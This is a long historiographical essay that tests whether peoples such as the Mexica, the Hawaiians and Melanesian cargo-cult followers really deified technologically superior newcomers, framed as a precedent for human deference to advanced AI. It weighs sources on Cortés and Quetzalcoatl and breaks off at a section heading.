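# Cargo Cults, "White Gods" and the Worship of Technologically Superior Outsiders as a Precedent for AI

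## The claim that people worship technologically superior newcomers

Apotheosis means turning a human being into a god. Historians also use the word for the tradition that the peoples of the Americas and the Pacific took the first Europeans they met for gods. Griffiths (2024), in *Fallen From Heaven*, writes that Western historians accepted this tradition uncritically through the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They began to doubt it in the 1950s and 1960s, when decolonization drew attention to how the peoples the Europeans met had seen these encounters. People still repeat the story, and often add the "cargo cults" of Melanesia, the islands north and east of Australia, where villagers in the twentieth century took up new rituals in the hope of receiving manufactured goods.

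In its strongest form, the claim is that any community will worship strangers whose ships, guns or aircraft it cannot explain. Because nothing in its experience suggests that people could make such things, the community supposedly concludes that the strangers are gods, and it submits because people don't fight gods. Historians have relied heavily on this idea of submission because it seems to explain how about five hundred Spaniards could bring down a state whose capital alone held a quarter of a million people. The critic Tzvetan Todorov wrote of the Mexicans' "paralyzing belief that the Spaniards are gods". Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, thinks the idea also survives because it is comfortable: it lets people attribute the defeat to excessive devotion without calling the losers less intelligent.

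Writers now apply this claim to AI because a system that outperformed people at nearly all intellectual work would also do things its users could not explain. Uyar (2024) opens *ASI as the New God* with Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic, and argues that people might believe such a system is as infallible as a god and stop questioning its decisions. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, on the religion site Patheos, religionprof (2026) worries less about machines rebelling than about humans treating "the work of their hands as divine".

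### Attribution, worship, deference, duration and cause

The rule combines several things that can vary independently. Attribution of divinity means calling a newcomer a god, a spirit or a returned ancestor, whether or not anything follows from it. Worship means prayer, offerings or ritual directed to the newcomer. Deference means obeying or yielding to him because people hold him to be divine. A village that hands over its pigs at gunpoint or sides with the stronger army is not deferring in this sense. Each of the three can last anywhere from an afternoon to several generations, and they need not last equally long. The cause can also vary. Unexplained technology may have led people to call the newcomer divine, but so may skin colour, the direction he came from, an older prophecy, or somebody's political interest in saying so.

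Attribution is hard to establish because "god" translates badly. Pye (2023), a scholar of religion, writes that European Christians saw divinity as singular, abstract and beyond comparison with humans, while many of the peoples they colonized saw it as diffuse, a matter of ordinary observation, and something a living person could have. Griffiths therefore sees no contradiction in Hawaiians regarding Captain Cook as a god, an ancestor spirit, a sacred high chief and a man all at once. Griffiths also writes that people in northeastern North America interpreted Europeans as shamans, as powerful spirits called manitou or as the returning dead, and that the great ships gave an impression of extraordinary power "but not divinity". Spirits and returning dead fall under the wide definition of attribution, but Griffiths seems to reserve "divinity" for something stronger. So two historians can agree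 on what happened in an encounter and still disagree about whether people took the newcomers for gods, which is a good reason to ask what people did next.

People can call newcomers supernatural without worshipping them, as an invented example shows. A schooner anchors off an island whose people believe that the dead live beyond the western reef. The crew are pale and came from the west, so the islanders call them by their word for ghosts. Nobody prays to them. The islanders charge a high price in nails for their yams and refuse to let the crew cut timber near a burial ground. After nine days of haggling, everyone has stopped thinking of the sailors as dead. The attribution was brief and involved no worship or deference. The ship's guns and rigging had nothing to do with it, since a fisherman drifting in from the west in a canoe would have got the same name. Yet the captain, who learned one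 word of the language, could sincerely report that the islanders thought him a god.

### The cases

*Imagined Apotheoses*, an essay on English voyagers in the Americas, names Hernán Cortés and James Cook as perhaps the two best-known examples. Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519 and marched inland to Tenochtitlan, the city of the Mexica, or Aztecs. In the familiar version, their ruler, Moctezuma, mistook him for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had left for the east and promised to return.

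James Cook anchored in a Hawaiian bay on 17 January 1779. Literary Hub's *How Do You Kill a God?* reprints an account in which a crowd of 10,000 was waiting, and a priest led him to a temple, wrapped him in red cloth and sacrificed a small pig to him. Hawaiians killed Cook the following month. Scholars still argue over whether the islanders had received him as their god Lono.

In the New Guinea Highlands, the meetings came much later. Australian prospectors and government patrols walked into densely settled valleys in the 1930s. For many communities there, this was first contact in the strict sense of meeting outsiders of whom they had no earlier experience.

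The Melanesian movements differ in that they arose among people who had already lived with Europeans, under colonial rule, for a generation or more. One of the earliest on record began in 1919 around Vailala, on the Gulf of Papua, where people predicted that the spirits of the dead would return on ghost steamships loaded with goods. Dozens more followed in other districts. On Tanna, an island in what is now Vanuatu, a shadowy figure called John Frum appeared in the late 1930s and told people to go back to the customs that missionaries had tried to suppress. He still has followers, and a smaller group there came to revere Prince Philip.

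### Colonial Melanesia and the meaning of "cargo"

Colonial rule in Melanesia began in the second half of the nineteenth century. By the 1920s Australia governed the eastern half of New Guinea, and Britain and France jointly ran the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu. Villagers experienced colonial rule mostly through missions, plantations and taxes. Missionaries preached the equality of all people before God and often tried to suppress local practice. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom 2018) explains that Presbyterians on Tanna tried to forbid kava, a mildly psychoactive drink that men took to commune with their ancestors' spirits. Plantations drew men away from home as labourers. The administration also demanded a head tax, a flat sum from each adult man, which people with little cash usually earned by working for wages or drying coconut for sale. The anthropologist Kenelm Burridge thought the humiliation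 mattered as much as the poverty, since Australians mostly treated Papua New Guineans as animals or children.

During the Pacific War, Japanese, Australian and American forces fought across the region from 1942, and Melanesians worked for both sides. American troops built bases in the New Hebrides and brought in supplies on a scale that no planter or missionary had matched. Fiji became independent in 1970, Papua New Guinea in 1975, Solomon Islands in 1978 and Vanuatu in 1980. After that, Lindstrom notes, few new movements of the classic kind appeared. Melanesians still did not build their own aircraft, so the fading of the movements is a first hint that colonial rule had more to do with them than unexplained machinery did. It is only a hint, because local authority was also changing in the same years.

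"Cargo" (*kago* in the region's Pidgin Englishes) means supplies or manufactured goods, such as tinned food, axes, cloth and sheet metal. In the movements it could also stand for money, respect, salvation or self-rule. The movements' prophets were local leaders who claimed to bring messages from ancestors, spirits or God. One of them, Mambu, had been a plantation worker and a Catholic convert, and led a movement near Bogia in New Guinea in the 1930s. He said that ancestral spirits inside a volcano were preparing cargo for the faithful, and that his followers would no longer have to pay the head tax. The authorities jailed him for six months.

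*The Trumpet Shall Sound* (1957), by Peter Worsley, gave what became the standard definition of a cargo cult. It describes "strange religious movements in the South Pacific" in which a prophet announces that a cataclysm is about to destroy everything. The prophet says that the ancestors, God, or "some other liberating power" will then arrive with all the goods people desire and begin an age of eternal bliss. This definition centres on millenarian belief, the expectation of a sudden, total and imminent change of the world. The term "cargo cult" first appeared in print in 1945, as an insult, and many anthropologists now avoid it.

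Worsley's definition does not fit the popular claim well, because the powers that bring the goods are ancestors or God. When Europeans appear in the prophecies at all, they are often thieves. In a common version, they intercepted cargo that the dead were sending to their own descendants. Followers did explain the origin of factory goods in religious terms, but believing that Europeans stole the cargo is different from worshipping Europeans.

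### What each kind of evidence can show

Texts from the time of a conquest help date a story by showing what an author claimed and by what year, but they are poor evidence of what the conquered people thought. According to Townsend, the only documents on the conquest of Mexico that an eyewitness undoubtedly wrote during the events are the letters of Cortés, which are "loaded with political agendas". No Indigenous account survives from the conquest years or from the 1520s and 1530s.

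Ships' journals were written closer to the events. An officer who wrote up his day the same evening is a fair witness that people knelt, or that a priest offered a pig, but he was guessing at what the kneeling meant from the few words of the language he knew. Histories of these voyages have also been selective. *Uncharted Seas*, a study of encounters between Europeans and Polynesians, objects that most accounts focus on captains and celebrity scientists, who were a minority of every crew.

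Recollections show how local people saw the newcomers' arrival, which journals do not. But people give them decades later, knowing how things turned out, and people don't like to have been caught unawares. Marilyn Strathern relates that when her colleague, the anthropologist Rena Lederman, arrived at Mendi in the New Guinea Highlands, people were eager to assure Lederman that they had not been caught unawares. Townsend suspects a similar motive behind the omens of the Spaniards' coming that young Mexica noblemen wrote down in the 1550s, since their families had included the priests and seers who ought to have known.

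For many early movements, the only contemporary record comes from colonial officials, who wrote because they saw disorder. They noted dates, places, arrests and outward behaviour. In 1922 F. E. Williams, the government anthropologist of Papua, investigated the events at Vailala, which officials and others were already calling the "Vailala Madness", and he kept the name. Such reports establish that people marched, danced and set tables with flowers, but they are much weaker evidence of why people did these things.

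Long fieldwork is the best remedy for that, because an anthropologist who learns the language and stays can find out what villagers mean by *kago* and whether their neighbours agree. But fieldworkers tended to arrive late. Burridge reached Bogia in the 1950s, about twenty years after Mambu's movement began, and Mambu had disappeared during the war.

Only a comparison of cases can show what caused these movements, because no single case can separate the effect of strange machines from that of taxes, sermons or war. Worsley covered about sixty movements, and Friedrich Steinbauer counted 185 in 1979. Such surveys carry over the faults of the reports they draw on. Lindstrom adds that the label "cargo cult" itself made observers more likely to find common features.

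### Subin's catalogue of accidental gods

The widest collection of deified outsiders is Anna Della Subin's *Accidental Gods* (2021), a history for general readers. In an interview for Mexico News Daily's *Did the Mexica consider Hernán Cortés a god?*, she defined an accidental god as someone who is made a god without seeking it. She said such gods are almost always men and have appeared on nearly every continent. Besides Cortés, Cook and Prince Philip, the book covers Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, Gandhi and General Douglas MacArthur. The review in the London Review of Books mentions Queen Victoria, who became a goddess in Orissa and seems to have accepted it calmly, and a British officer killed in southern India in 1809, to whose spirit villagers left brandy and cigars.

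Subin's book covers an impressive range of cases, but it cannot settle whether the popular claim is true, and she does not intend it to. She studies how people created, edited and reused such stories, often to justify conquest, and she told Mexico News Daily that she was not seeking to reveal "what really happened" when Moctezuma met Cortés. Pye objects that she applies the idea of deification loosely, using it for both individual men and the "deification of whiteness", without a theoretical framework that covers both. The book also leaves out encounters in which nobody was called a god, so the number of cases in it does not show how often superior technology leads to worship.

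The catalogue does help to show that people can worship an outsider without being awed by his technology or deferring to him. Jamaican preachers began to proclaim Haile Selassie divine in the early 1930s, from across an ocean, because of his coronation and a hope of Black liberation. Unexplained machines played no part. Worship of him has continued since his death in 1975. Believers did not defer to him when he urged them to stop. According to the review in 4Columns, the more he insisted, the more they took his refusal as proof.

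In 1925, spirits called the Hauka possessed people in the village of Chikal, in Niger, who set up a parody of the colonial administration in the bush, with wooden rifles. The French district commissioner, a Corsican named Major Crociccia, imprisoned them, beat the woman through whom the spirits had first spoken, and announced that he was stronger than the Hauka. According to the London Review of Books, the prisoners believed him. They adopted a new spirit, "the Corsican", who was Crociccia himself, and used his divine strength to break down the prison and escape.

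## How the story of Cortés as a returning god was written down

No surviving text from Moctezuma's lifetime contains the story that he took Cortés for the returning Quetzalcoatl. In the fullest versions, Quetzalcoatl had named the year of his return. The parts of the story appear across half a dozen texts written between 1520 and about 1570, some in Spanish and others in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and their neighbours, whom historians together call Nahuas.

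### Cortés's letter to the emperor

Cortés signed his second letter to the emperor Charles V on 30 October 1520, less than a year after he first met Moctezuma. No other writer was so close to the events, but he was in serious trouble. Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* explains that he had left Cuba without the governor's permission, which legally made him a traitor. The Mexica had also recently driven him out of Tenochtitlan, killing between 400 and 600 of his men.

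*Quetzalcóatl-Cortés en la conquista de México* (León-Portilla, 1974) reprints two speeches that Moctezuma makes in the letter. In private, he tells Cortés that his people are not native to the land. A lord brought their ancestors there and went home. When he came back for them, they had married local women and built towns, and they refused to follow him or accept him as ruler. He left again, and Moctezuma's people have always believed that his descendants would come to subjugate them. Because Cortés comes from where the sun rises and speaks of a great king who sent him, Moctezuma concludes that this king is their rightful lord. He then repeats this in public to the lords of the surrounding cities and orders them to pay Cortés the tribute they had paid Moctezuma. The lords weep for a long time and agree in front of a notary, whose papers Cortés says he later lost.

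Moctezuma never calls this lord a god and never uses the name Quetzalcoatl. He identifies Charles V with the lord's line, and Cortés is only the king's captain. Elsewhere in the letter he lifts his clothes to show that he is flesh and blood, "like you and all other men". Townsend allows that Cortés may have invented this, but she sees no political reason for him to do so. She suspects it was Moctezuma's courtly way of telling the Spaniards that he did not think they were gods either.

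The speeches were useful to Cortés legally. According to John Elliott and other historians whom Townsend follows, Charles could lawfully annex only territories that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had already sworn loyalty, the uprising that followed was a rebellion, and Cortés had been putting it down on Charles's behalf. The historian Francis Brooks doubts Cortés's related claim that he arrested Moctezuma within a week and ruled through him from November to May. During those months Cortés told nobody outside Mexico of his success, although he had men who could build ships.

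Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar and fierce critic of the conquest, heard Cortés himself claim that Moctezuma had submitted voluntarily. León-Portilla quotes his recollection from a Latin work first published in 1968. Las Casas told Cortés that if Moctezuma had submitted at all, it was out of fear of the horses and firearms. Someone else asked whether Moctezuma hadn't sent messengers with gifts, begging the Spaniards to leave. Cortés roared with laughter and said that Moctezuma had done so more than thirty times. Las Casas was a hostile witness, but the anecdote fits other reports that Moctezuma tried to keep the Spaniards away.

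Townsend thinks the speech of welcome that Cortés reported was loosely based on something Moctezuma said, but that Moctezuma's words did not include a surrender. The speech follows the style of courtly Nahuatl, and it includes things that Spaniards could hardly have known so early, such as that the Mexica were migrants with a long history of banished kings. Matthew Restall took a similar view in a 2018 book. Martínez Baracs (2021), reviewing Stefan Heep's *How Did the "White" God Come to Mexico?*, summarizes their shared position that Cortés misread or twisted Nahua formulas of politeness. These were much like the Mexican custom of inviting a guest into "your humble house" without meaning to give the house away.

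This reading is plausible, but no Nahuatl record of the speech survives from the time to test it against. Guilhem Olivier, in a chapter of *1519 Los europeos en Mesoamérica* (2021), by Matos Moctezuma, Olivier and colleagues, lists three other conquistadors who wrote about one or both of the speeches, and a fourth, Francisco Flores, who testified about Moctezuma's speech at the official inquiry into Cortés's conduct in 1529. Two of the written accounts date from the 1560s, and their writers could have read earlier histories. Flores's earlier testimony is harder to dismiss. Together, these accounts make it likely that Moctezuma gave some sort of speech, but they don't show that he called the returning lord a god.

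### The Annals of Tlatelolco, Motolinía and López de Gómara

The Annals of Tlatelolco may be the oldest Nahua account of the conquest. Its anonymous writers came from Tlatelolco, a city neighbouring Tenochtitlan, which had conquered it before the Spaniards arrived. Townsend's *New Approaches to the Study of the Early Post-Conquest Nahuas* describes a Nahua annals tradition in which different speakers came forward in turn to give their view of the same events. The writers of the Tlatelolco annals were probably keeping a community record, a motive that gives less reason for suspicion than Cortés's.

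León-Portilla dates these annals to 1528, seven years after Tenochtitlan fell. Townsend thinks people wrote them down in the mid-1540s, possibly from a story somebody had memorized in the late 1520s, and Olivier puts them in the 1550s. The date matters because few other sources date from the early years. If the annals are from 1528, Nahuas were writing about the newcomers in their own language only four years after the first large party of friars arrived. By the mid-1540s, missionaries had been at work for two decades and had been teaching noblemen's sons at a school in Tlatelolco since 1536, so a story about gods from the sea could have come partly from the missionaries.

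Dating the text to 1528 would strengthen the case that Moctezuma's envoys treated Cortés as some kind of divine being, but it would not show that they took him for Quetzalcoatl. In the passage León-Portilla quotes, Moctezuma's envoy brings Cortés gold, featherwork and an offering of blood, but nobody mentions Quetzalcoatl or a promised return. León-Portilla recognizes a god's insignia among the gifts partly by comparing them with a fuller list in the Florentine Codex, which is a later text.

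The name Quetzalcoatl appears in the work of Toribio de Benavente, a friar who called himself Motolinía, Nahuatl for "poor one". He arrived in 1524 with the first twelve Franciscan missionaries. Hall writes in *Between Gods and Men* (2012) that Motolinía began his history in 1536, chiefly to record the conversion of the Nahuas, and that it stayed unpublished until 1858. Motolinía had good informants, including Malinche, who had interpreted for Cortés. In his version, Quetzalcoatl was a man whom people later made into a god. He had gone away to build up other lands, and people were waiting for him to return. When they saw Cortés's white sails, they said that their god was coming and bringing his own temples by sea. After the Spaniards landed, the people decided that it was "not their god, but rather many gods".

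This seems to be the earliest surviving text that connects Cortés with Quetzalcoatl, and in it the identification ends when the Spaniards land. Townsend thinks Motolinía added the "many gods" to fix the story when he remembered that all the Spaniards were supposed to have been gods. She also points out that turning a dead hero into a god was a familiar device in European writing about pagans.

Francisco López de Gómara first put the identification into print in 1552. He had been Cortés's chaplain in Spain and never went to Mexico. He writes that when people on the coast saw the ships, they said that Quetzalcoatl, the god of the air, was coming with his temples on his back. The image is so close to Motolinía's that Gómara had probably seen the friar's manuscript or shared a source with him. León-Portilla notes that the story served Cortés's posthumous reputation well, because it presented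 him as receiving a kingdom from a ruler who expected his lord's return, rather than as an aggressor.

Gómara also writes that after the Spaniards massacred people at Cholula, a city on the road to Tenochtitlan, the devil told Moctezuma that Quetzalcoatl, the god of Cholula, was angry at receiving so few sacrifices and had taken the strangers' side. León-Portilla treats this as further support for the identification. It seems to fit badly, though, since a god who sides with the strangers sounds like their ally rather than one of them. Most later historians took the identification from Gómara anyway, because his book was in print while the Nahuatl texts stayed in archives until the twentieth century.

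### Book Twelve and the omens

The fullest version of the story is in Book Twelve of the Florentine Codex, an encyclopedia of Nahua life in Nahuatl and Spanish. The Franciscan Bernardino de Sahagún organized the work. His Nahua assistants, young men whom the friars had educated, interviewed old men and wrote the Nahuatl text, finishing a first draft in 1555. Sahagún added the Spanish and kept revising. He later complained that the draft had wrongly included some things and wrongly left out others.

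In Book Twelve, Moctezuma hears of the landing and acts "as if he thought" that the newcomer was Quetzalcoatl coming to find his throne. He sends the god's regalia to the coast. When the two men meet, he tells Cortés that earlier kings were only keeping the throne for him and had foretold that he would come to it. Like the speech in Cortés's letter, this one does not name the returning lord. Anyone who reads the letter's version as courtesy could read much of this speech the same way.

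Townsend finds several problems with the story. In an earlier chapter, Moctezuma's officials have already taken another Spaniard, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which weakens the coincidence of Cortés arriving in the promised year. Quetzalcoatl was also not among the most prominent gods of Tenochtitlan. He was prominent in Cholula, but Cholula was the only city in the empire to mount a concerted attack on Cortés as he marched inland.

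James Lockhart, who edited and translated the Nahuatl accounts of the conquest, observed that Book Twelve reads like two documents. The first part, from the sighting of sails to the Spanish attack on dancers at a religious festival, is like a fable, with comets and a terrified king. The second, from the uprising after the festival onward, reads like a military record. Townsend attributes the difference to which witnesses were still alive. Old men in the 1550s could have fought as young warriors and remembered the battles well, but they could not have sat in Moctezuma's council, and his closest advisers had died in the conquest. The identification of Cortés with Quetzalcoatl appears in the first part, which covers the events the informants were least able to know about.

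That part also contains the omens, comets and other signs that warn the Mexica of disaster in the decade before the Spaniards arrive. Few other writers knew of them. One who did, the chronicler Diego Muñoz Camargo, claimed in 1580 that people in his city of Tlaxcala had been preoccupied with such signs. But he listed the same ones and described them in relation to Tenochtitlan, so Lockhart concludes that he cannot have got them from Tlaxcalan tradition. Felipe Fernández-Armesto found that the list closely matches omens in Greek and Latin books that Sahagún's students could read.

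These students came from the families whose seers had been blamed for failing to foresee the Spaniards, and the accusation still stung decades later. In a history by Diego Durán, a Dominican who grew up among Nahuatl speakers, Moctezuma angrily calls his seers tricksters who only pretend to know the future. A story in which the signs appeared and the seers read them correctly would clear the families of blame. Kevin Terraciano has suggested a less flattering motive to Townsend, which is that the students, most of whom came from Tlatelolco, may have enjoyed describing panic at the court that had conquered their ancestors. Both explanations are guesses about motive, and both could be true.

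Book Twelve reached a mass readership only in the twentieth century. León-Portilla included long passages from it in an anthology that appeared in English in 1962 as *The Broken Spears* and in at least eleven other languages. Townsend admires the anthology for conveying the fear and anger of the defeated, but objects that it treats words from a generation later as a plain record of what people thought in 1519.

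### How the parts of the return story came together

In *The Aztec Kings*, Gillespie (1989) argues that sixteenth-century writers recast the history of the Mexica kings to make sense of the conquest. Townsend reports that Gillespie examined every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears. The sources that go back before the conquest (painted books, temple remains and descriptions of old ceremonies) show a feathered serpent who crossed between earth and sky and could take the form of the wind. Priests bore his name as a title. The Mexica connected him with the Toltecs, an older people whose heirs they claimed to be, and with the year One Reed, which recurred every 52 years and corresponded to 1519. Townsend finds no evidence of an ancient myth in which this god leaves or promises to return.

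The god's departure comes from stories about a man. In three Spanish texts of the 1530s, two would-be kings fight and one of them leads his followers away. Other texts call this man Huemac or Topiltzin. In some he rules the Toltec city of Tollan, in some the city falls when he goes into exile, and occasionally someone prophesies his return. Spanish writers began to call him Quetzalcoatl in the 1540s, while a Nahuatl history from the same years still called him Huemac. According to Gillespie, all the elements first appear together in the 1560s, when Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex.

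That date applies only to the complete story. About twenty years earlier, Motolinía had already linked the sails of Cortés to the expected return of a departed Quetzalcoatl. The claim that people on the coast thought of Quetzalcoatl is therefore older than the complete story, but it still comes from a Spanish friar writing some two decades after the landing.

According to Townsend, the first Nahua to combine all the elements of the story was a contributor to the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, which anonymous compilers finished in about 1570, half a century after the landing. She thinks the story appealed to that generation because it explained why their forebears had defended themselves so badly. In the annals' passage on the landing, however, people at Cuetlaxtla, near the coast, take the Spaniards for gods and call them 4-Wind, Tonatiuh and Quetzalcoatl. León-Portilla notes that 4-Wind was another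 name for a form of Quetzalcoatl, but Tonatiuh was the sun. The passage therefore describes people giving a group of strangers the names of more than one god, which is different from recognizing one returning lord.

The story of Quetzalcoatl as a wandering holy man also suited Spanish priests, many of whom believed that a Christian saint, usually identified as the apostle Thomas, had visited the Americas long before. In their version, Quetzalcoatl became a man of peace who hated human sacrifice. His white skin is also a late addition. Martínez Baracs, who otherwise defends the Nahua sources, calls it an invention foreign to the conquest and traces Quetzalcoatl's European looks to Las Casas and later historians.

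The story grew even within the work of one author. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of the kings of Texcoco, near Tenochtitlan, wrote several histories from about 1600, and Townsend traces the changes across them. In an early work he describes the rise and fall of Topiltzin without mentioning Quetzalcoatl, a flight by sea or a promise to return. Later he adds a sinless hero named Quetzalcoatl who came from the east and would come again. In his last and largest history, this hero has a chapter to himself, sails away, and promises that when he returns his children will rule the earth.

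### The case for an older belief

The Austrian historian Victor Frankl went further than Townsend, arguing in 1966 that Cortés had invented both of Moctezuma's speeches to present Charles V as a universal emperor, and that they had nothing to do with Quetzalcoatl. He thought Gómara and Sahagún's circle added the myth later.

León-Portilla replies to him in a 1974 article. León-Portilla concedes that Cortés very probably made the speeches up and that they served a legal purpose. But he thinks the lord in them who leaves and comes back resembles the lord of Tollan too closely to be a coincidence. He cites several Nahua and Maya texts that tell of Quetzalcoatl's appearances and returns in passages unconnected with the conquest. He argues that Cortés exploited a real tradition, which he learned of on the coast when Moctezuma's envoys dressed him in the god's regalia and he asked his interpreters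 what it meant.

The Maya and Nahua parallels are the strongest evidence in this argument because they were not written to explain Cortés. They make it more likely that stories of a returning ruler circulated before 1519, but they can't prove it, because these versions were recorded after the conquest. The scene on the coast is weaker evidence, because only Book Twelve identifies the regalia as Quetzalcoatl's, and it does so in the half that reads like a fable.

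Heep, a German independent scholar, has recently supported Frankl's view. In *How Did the “White” God Come to Mexico?* (Heep 2019), he calls Quetzalcoatl's "biography" an Aztec invention. Martínez Baracs objects that Heep dismisses Sahagún's informants as young, Christianized and ignorant while relying on the Florentine Codex throughout. Sahagún wrote that men who had been in the conquest were still alive and had given the account. That is a fair answer to Heep, but it doesn't address Lockhart's point that such men knew the war and not the court.

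She is sharply critical of Townsend. In her view, Townsend belongs to a group of American historians who claim moral superiority over older scholarship, much of it Mexican, and use the charge of racism as a smokescreen. She grants that the story may be exaggerated or even false, but asks whether it was unthinkable that the Nahuas, "at least initially and sporadically", took such strange invaders for gods. She is right that being insulting doesn't make a conclusion false. But she also accuses Townsend of treating belief in Spanish technological superiority as racist, although Townsend puts that superiority at the centre of her own explanation and insists only that it had nothing to do with intelligence. Her question is also about gods in general, so even if the Nahuas did take the Spaniards for gods, that wouldn't show that they took Cortés for Quetzalcoatl.

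Other specialists still defend the older view. According to the publisher's description of his study of the Toltec ruler, in the University Press of Colorado's *Mesoamerican Worlds Series*, H. B. Nicholson thought the expected return "probably played a role" in Moctezuma's peaceable reception of Cortés. Olivier argues from Nahua ideas of time, in which Quetzalcoatl and his rival Tezcatlipoca took turns ruling the ages of the world. The Mexica lived in an age that belonged to a god close to Tezcatlipoca, so on this view Quetzalcoatl's return was due, and One Reed was his year. Olivier also cites a witness at an idolatry trial in 1539 who said that "the gods", meaning the Christians, had been expected to arrive.

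The trial testimony shows that talk of an expected arrival was older than Gómara's book, although the witness named no particular god. The argument from cyclical time could support either side. It helps explain how Moctezuma might have connected Cortés with Quetzalcoatl in 1519. But Gillespie uses the same conception of time to explain why Nahua historians would have made the connection afterwards, because they expected the past to follow a pattern and revised their accounts to fit it.

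The texts show that by the 1550s some Nahuas said their parents' generation had taken Cortés for Quetzalcoatl, but not that anyone believed it when he landed. Moctezuma may well have spoken of an ancestral lord who was expected to return, but in the only account written within a year of his meeting with Cortés, that lord is a human ruler whose heir is the king of Spain.

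## What the Mexica called the Spaniards and how they treated them

Historians on both sides accept that Nahuas called the Spaniards *teteo*, but they disagree about what the word meant and what followed from its use. *Teteo* is the plural of *teotl*, which sixteenth-century dictionaries translate as "god". The Spaniards wrote *teotl* as *teul*, plural *teules*. Several conquistadors insisted that people had called them this, although Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. The Nahua students who worked on Book Twelve in the 1550s also believed that their parents had addressed the Spaniards this way. Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods*, trusts them more on this than on most things, because a form of address was harder to reinterpret afterwards.

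Nahuas normally identified a person by city-state or by social role, such as prince or tribute collector. Neither worked for the Spaniards, who came from no known city and did not yet rule anyone in Mexico. "People of Castile" came into use only after Nahuas knew them better. Nahuas also had no word for "Indian", so one writer described the interpreter Malinche as "a woman, one of us people here". In Durán's history, Malinche speaks of "the leader of these men" in one exchange and "these gods" in the next, where she relays that the gods kiss the envoys' hands and will eat.

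### What teotl could mean

The dictionaries are weaker evidence than they look. Friars and Nahuas had worked together for years before anyone compiled them, and that work had changed what religious words meant. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a conquistador who wrote his memoirs in the 1560s, explained *teule* as "god" or "demon". Townsend thinks "demon" captured something accurate about the word, though it might only reflect prejudice, since Christians called all the Nahua gods devils. She argues that a teotl could be a capricious immortal whom people could not control, or a human who impersonated one in a ceremony.

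The fullest study of the word *teteo* ("gods") is Bassett's *The fate of earthly things* (2015). In the first chapter, *Meeting the Gods*, she objects that scholars keep reading their own idea of God into the Nahuatl. Translators can do this even through punctuation. In the passage where Moctezuma learns that the newcomers want to see his face, León-Portilla's version puts "gods" in quotation marks, suggesting that the Nahuas didn't quite mean it, while another standard translation omits them. Bassett describes teteo as marvellous and valuable beings, each with its own possessions, calendar dates and occupations. A person who put on a god's possessions could become its *teixiptla*, or localized embodiment.

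That gives Moctezuma's gifts a different meaning. According to Book Twelve, they included the attire of several gods, among them Quetzalcoatl and his rival Tezcatlipoca. One piece was a turquoise mask attached to a plumed crown, so anyone who wore the crown also wore the mask. Bassett suggests that Mexica observers thought Cortés might become a god's embodiment by wearing these things, and that they could then sacrifice him. The Spaniards saw only that people were treating their captain as a god. Townsend also finds it conceivable that *teotl* marked the Spaniards as possible victims. If so, the Mexica could have treated Cortés as a god without submitting to him, and even while planning to kill him. But this is an inference about intentions from a list of gifts, and the most detailed descriptions of the attire are in Sahagún's Spanish text rather than in the Nahuatl.

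A fourth reading makes the word even less religious. Haly (2000), in *Spanish "Gods"*, a post to a Nahuatl mailing list, wrote that Nahuas also called their own rulers *teotl*. Commoners could not look directly at Moctezuma any more than at the sun, and Haly thought both kings and Spaniards were "man-gods" of this kind. But he cited no text, and his reading is hard to reconcile with how Nahua writers used the word once the Spaniards had become rulers.

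### Heredia, the sorcerers and the angry priest

Díaz tells a story, as a joke, about an old Basque musketeer named Heredia, who had a scarred face, a huge beard and one blind eye, and was lame in one leg. When local chiefs wanted help against the Mexica, Cortés sent Heredia off through the forest with them. Heredia fired his musket in the air as they went, and the chiefs told other towns that they were bringing a *teule* to kill the Mexica. Townsend concludes that people saw the Spaniards as bizarre sorcerers who owed allegiance to nobody and might be turned against the empire's tax collectors. *Teule* could still have meant a frightening god, though the story doesn't suggest a glorious white one. The chiefs also had their own reasons for advertising a dangerous ally.

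Durán reports that Moctezuma sent sorcerers against the approaching Spaniards. Townsend sees a contradiction in this, because sorcerers fought human enemies, not gods. Durán's narrator seems to notice it too, and has an adviser remark tactfully that the attempt will probably be useless. Soon afterwards Moctezuma prepares to "receive the gods", but in the same paragraph he asks who "these men" are.

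The same contradiction appears within a single chapter, *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 08*, translated by Lockhart. The Nahua writers say that Moctezuma worshipped the Spaniards as gods, but also that he sent witches and rainmakers to cast spells or the evil eye on them, so that they would fall sick, die or turn back. Elders and warriors went on the same mission to keep the Spaniards fed and satisfied. The spells failed, and the men returned and told him, "We are not their match; we are as nothing." Moctezuma then ordered his officials again to give the Spaniards whatever they needed, this time on pain of death. The sorcery doesn't prove that he thought the Spaniards human, since he may have tried it because he was unsure what they were. But he was feeding them while trying to make them ill, so his good treatment of them isn't in itself a sign of devotion.

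During the siege, the word "gods" appears alongside hostile ones. *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 39*, in Lockhart's translation, calls the Spaniards "our enemies" as the two sides lie still and wait. The Mexica rulers then discuss how to submit and what tribute they will owe. When Cuauhtemoc, the last Mexica king, sets out by boat to surrender, the people weep and say he is going to give himself "to the gods, the Spaniards".

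After the surrender, Townsend notes, the defeated Mexica began to call the Spaniards "our lords", an ordinary political title. But during an argument over gold, a leading priest lost his temper, called Cortés "the god, the Captain", and refused to pay. Cuauhtemoc calmed him and went back to "lord". In other Nahuatl texts, first Cortés and then the viceroy receive the title *tlatoani*, or king, once they hold authority. Townsend infers that *teotl*, the word translated as "god", suited powerful people with whom the speaker had no political relationship, and that "lord" replaced it when the speaker accepted that he was a subject. The priest's outburst is her best evidence, because he used the supposedly reverent word while refusing to obey.

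Even a single author's accounts could differ. Chimalpahin, a Nahua historian from Chalco, described the Spaniards as foreign invaders in the annals he wrote for Nahua readers. But when he annotated Gómara's history, according to *Meeting the Gods*, he repeated and elaborated Gómara's claim that people had thought the Spaniards were gods.

### The offerings of blood

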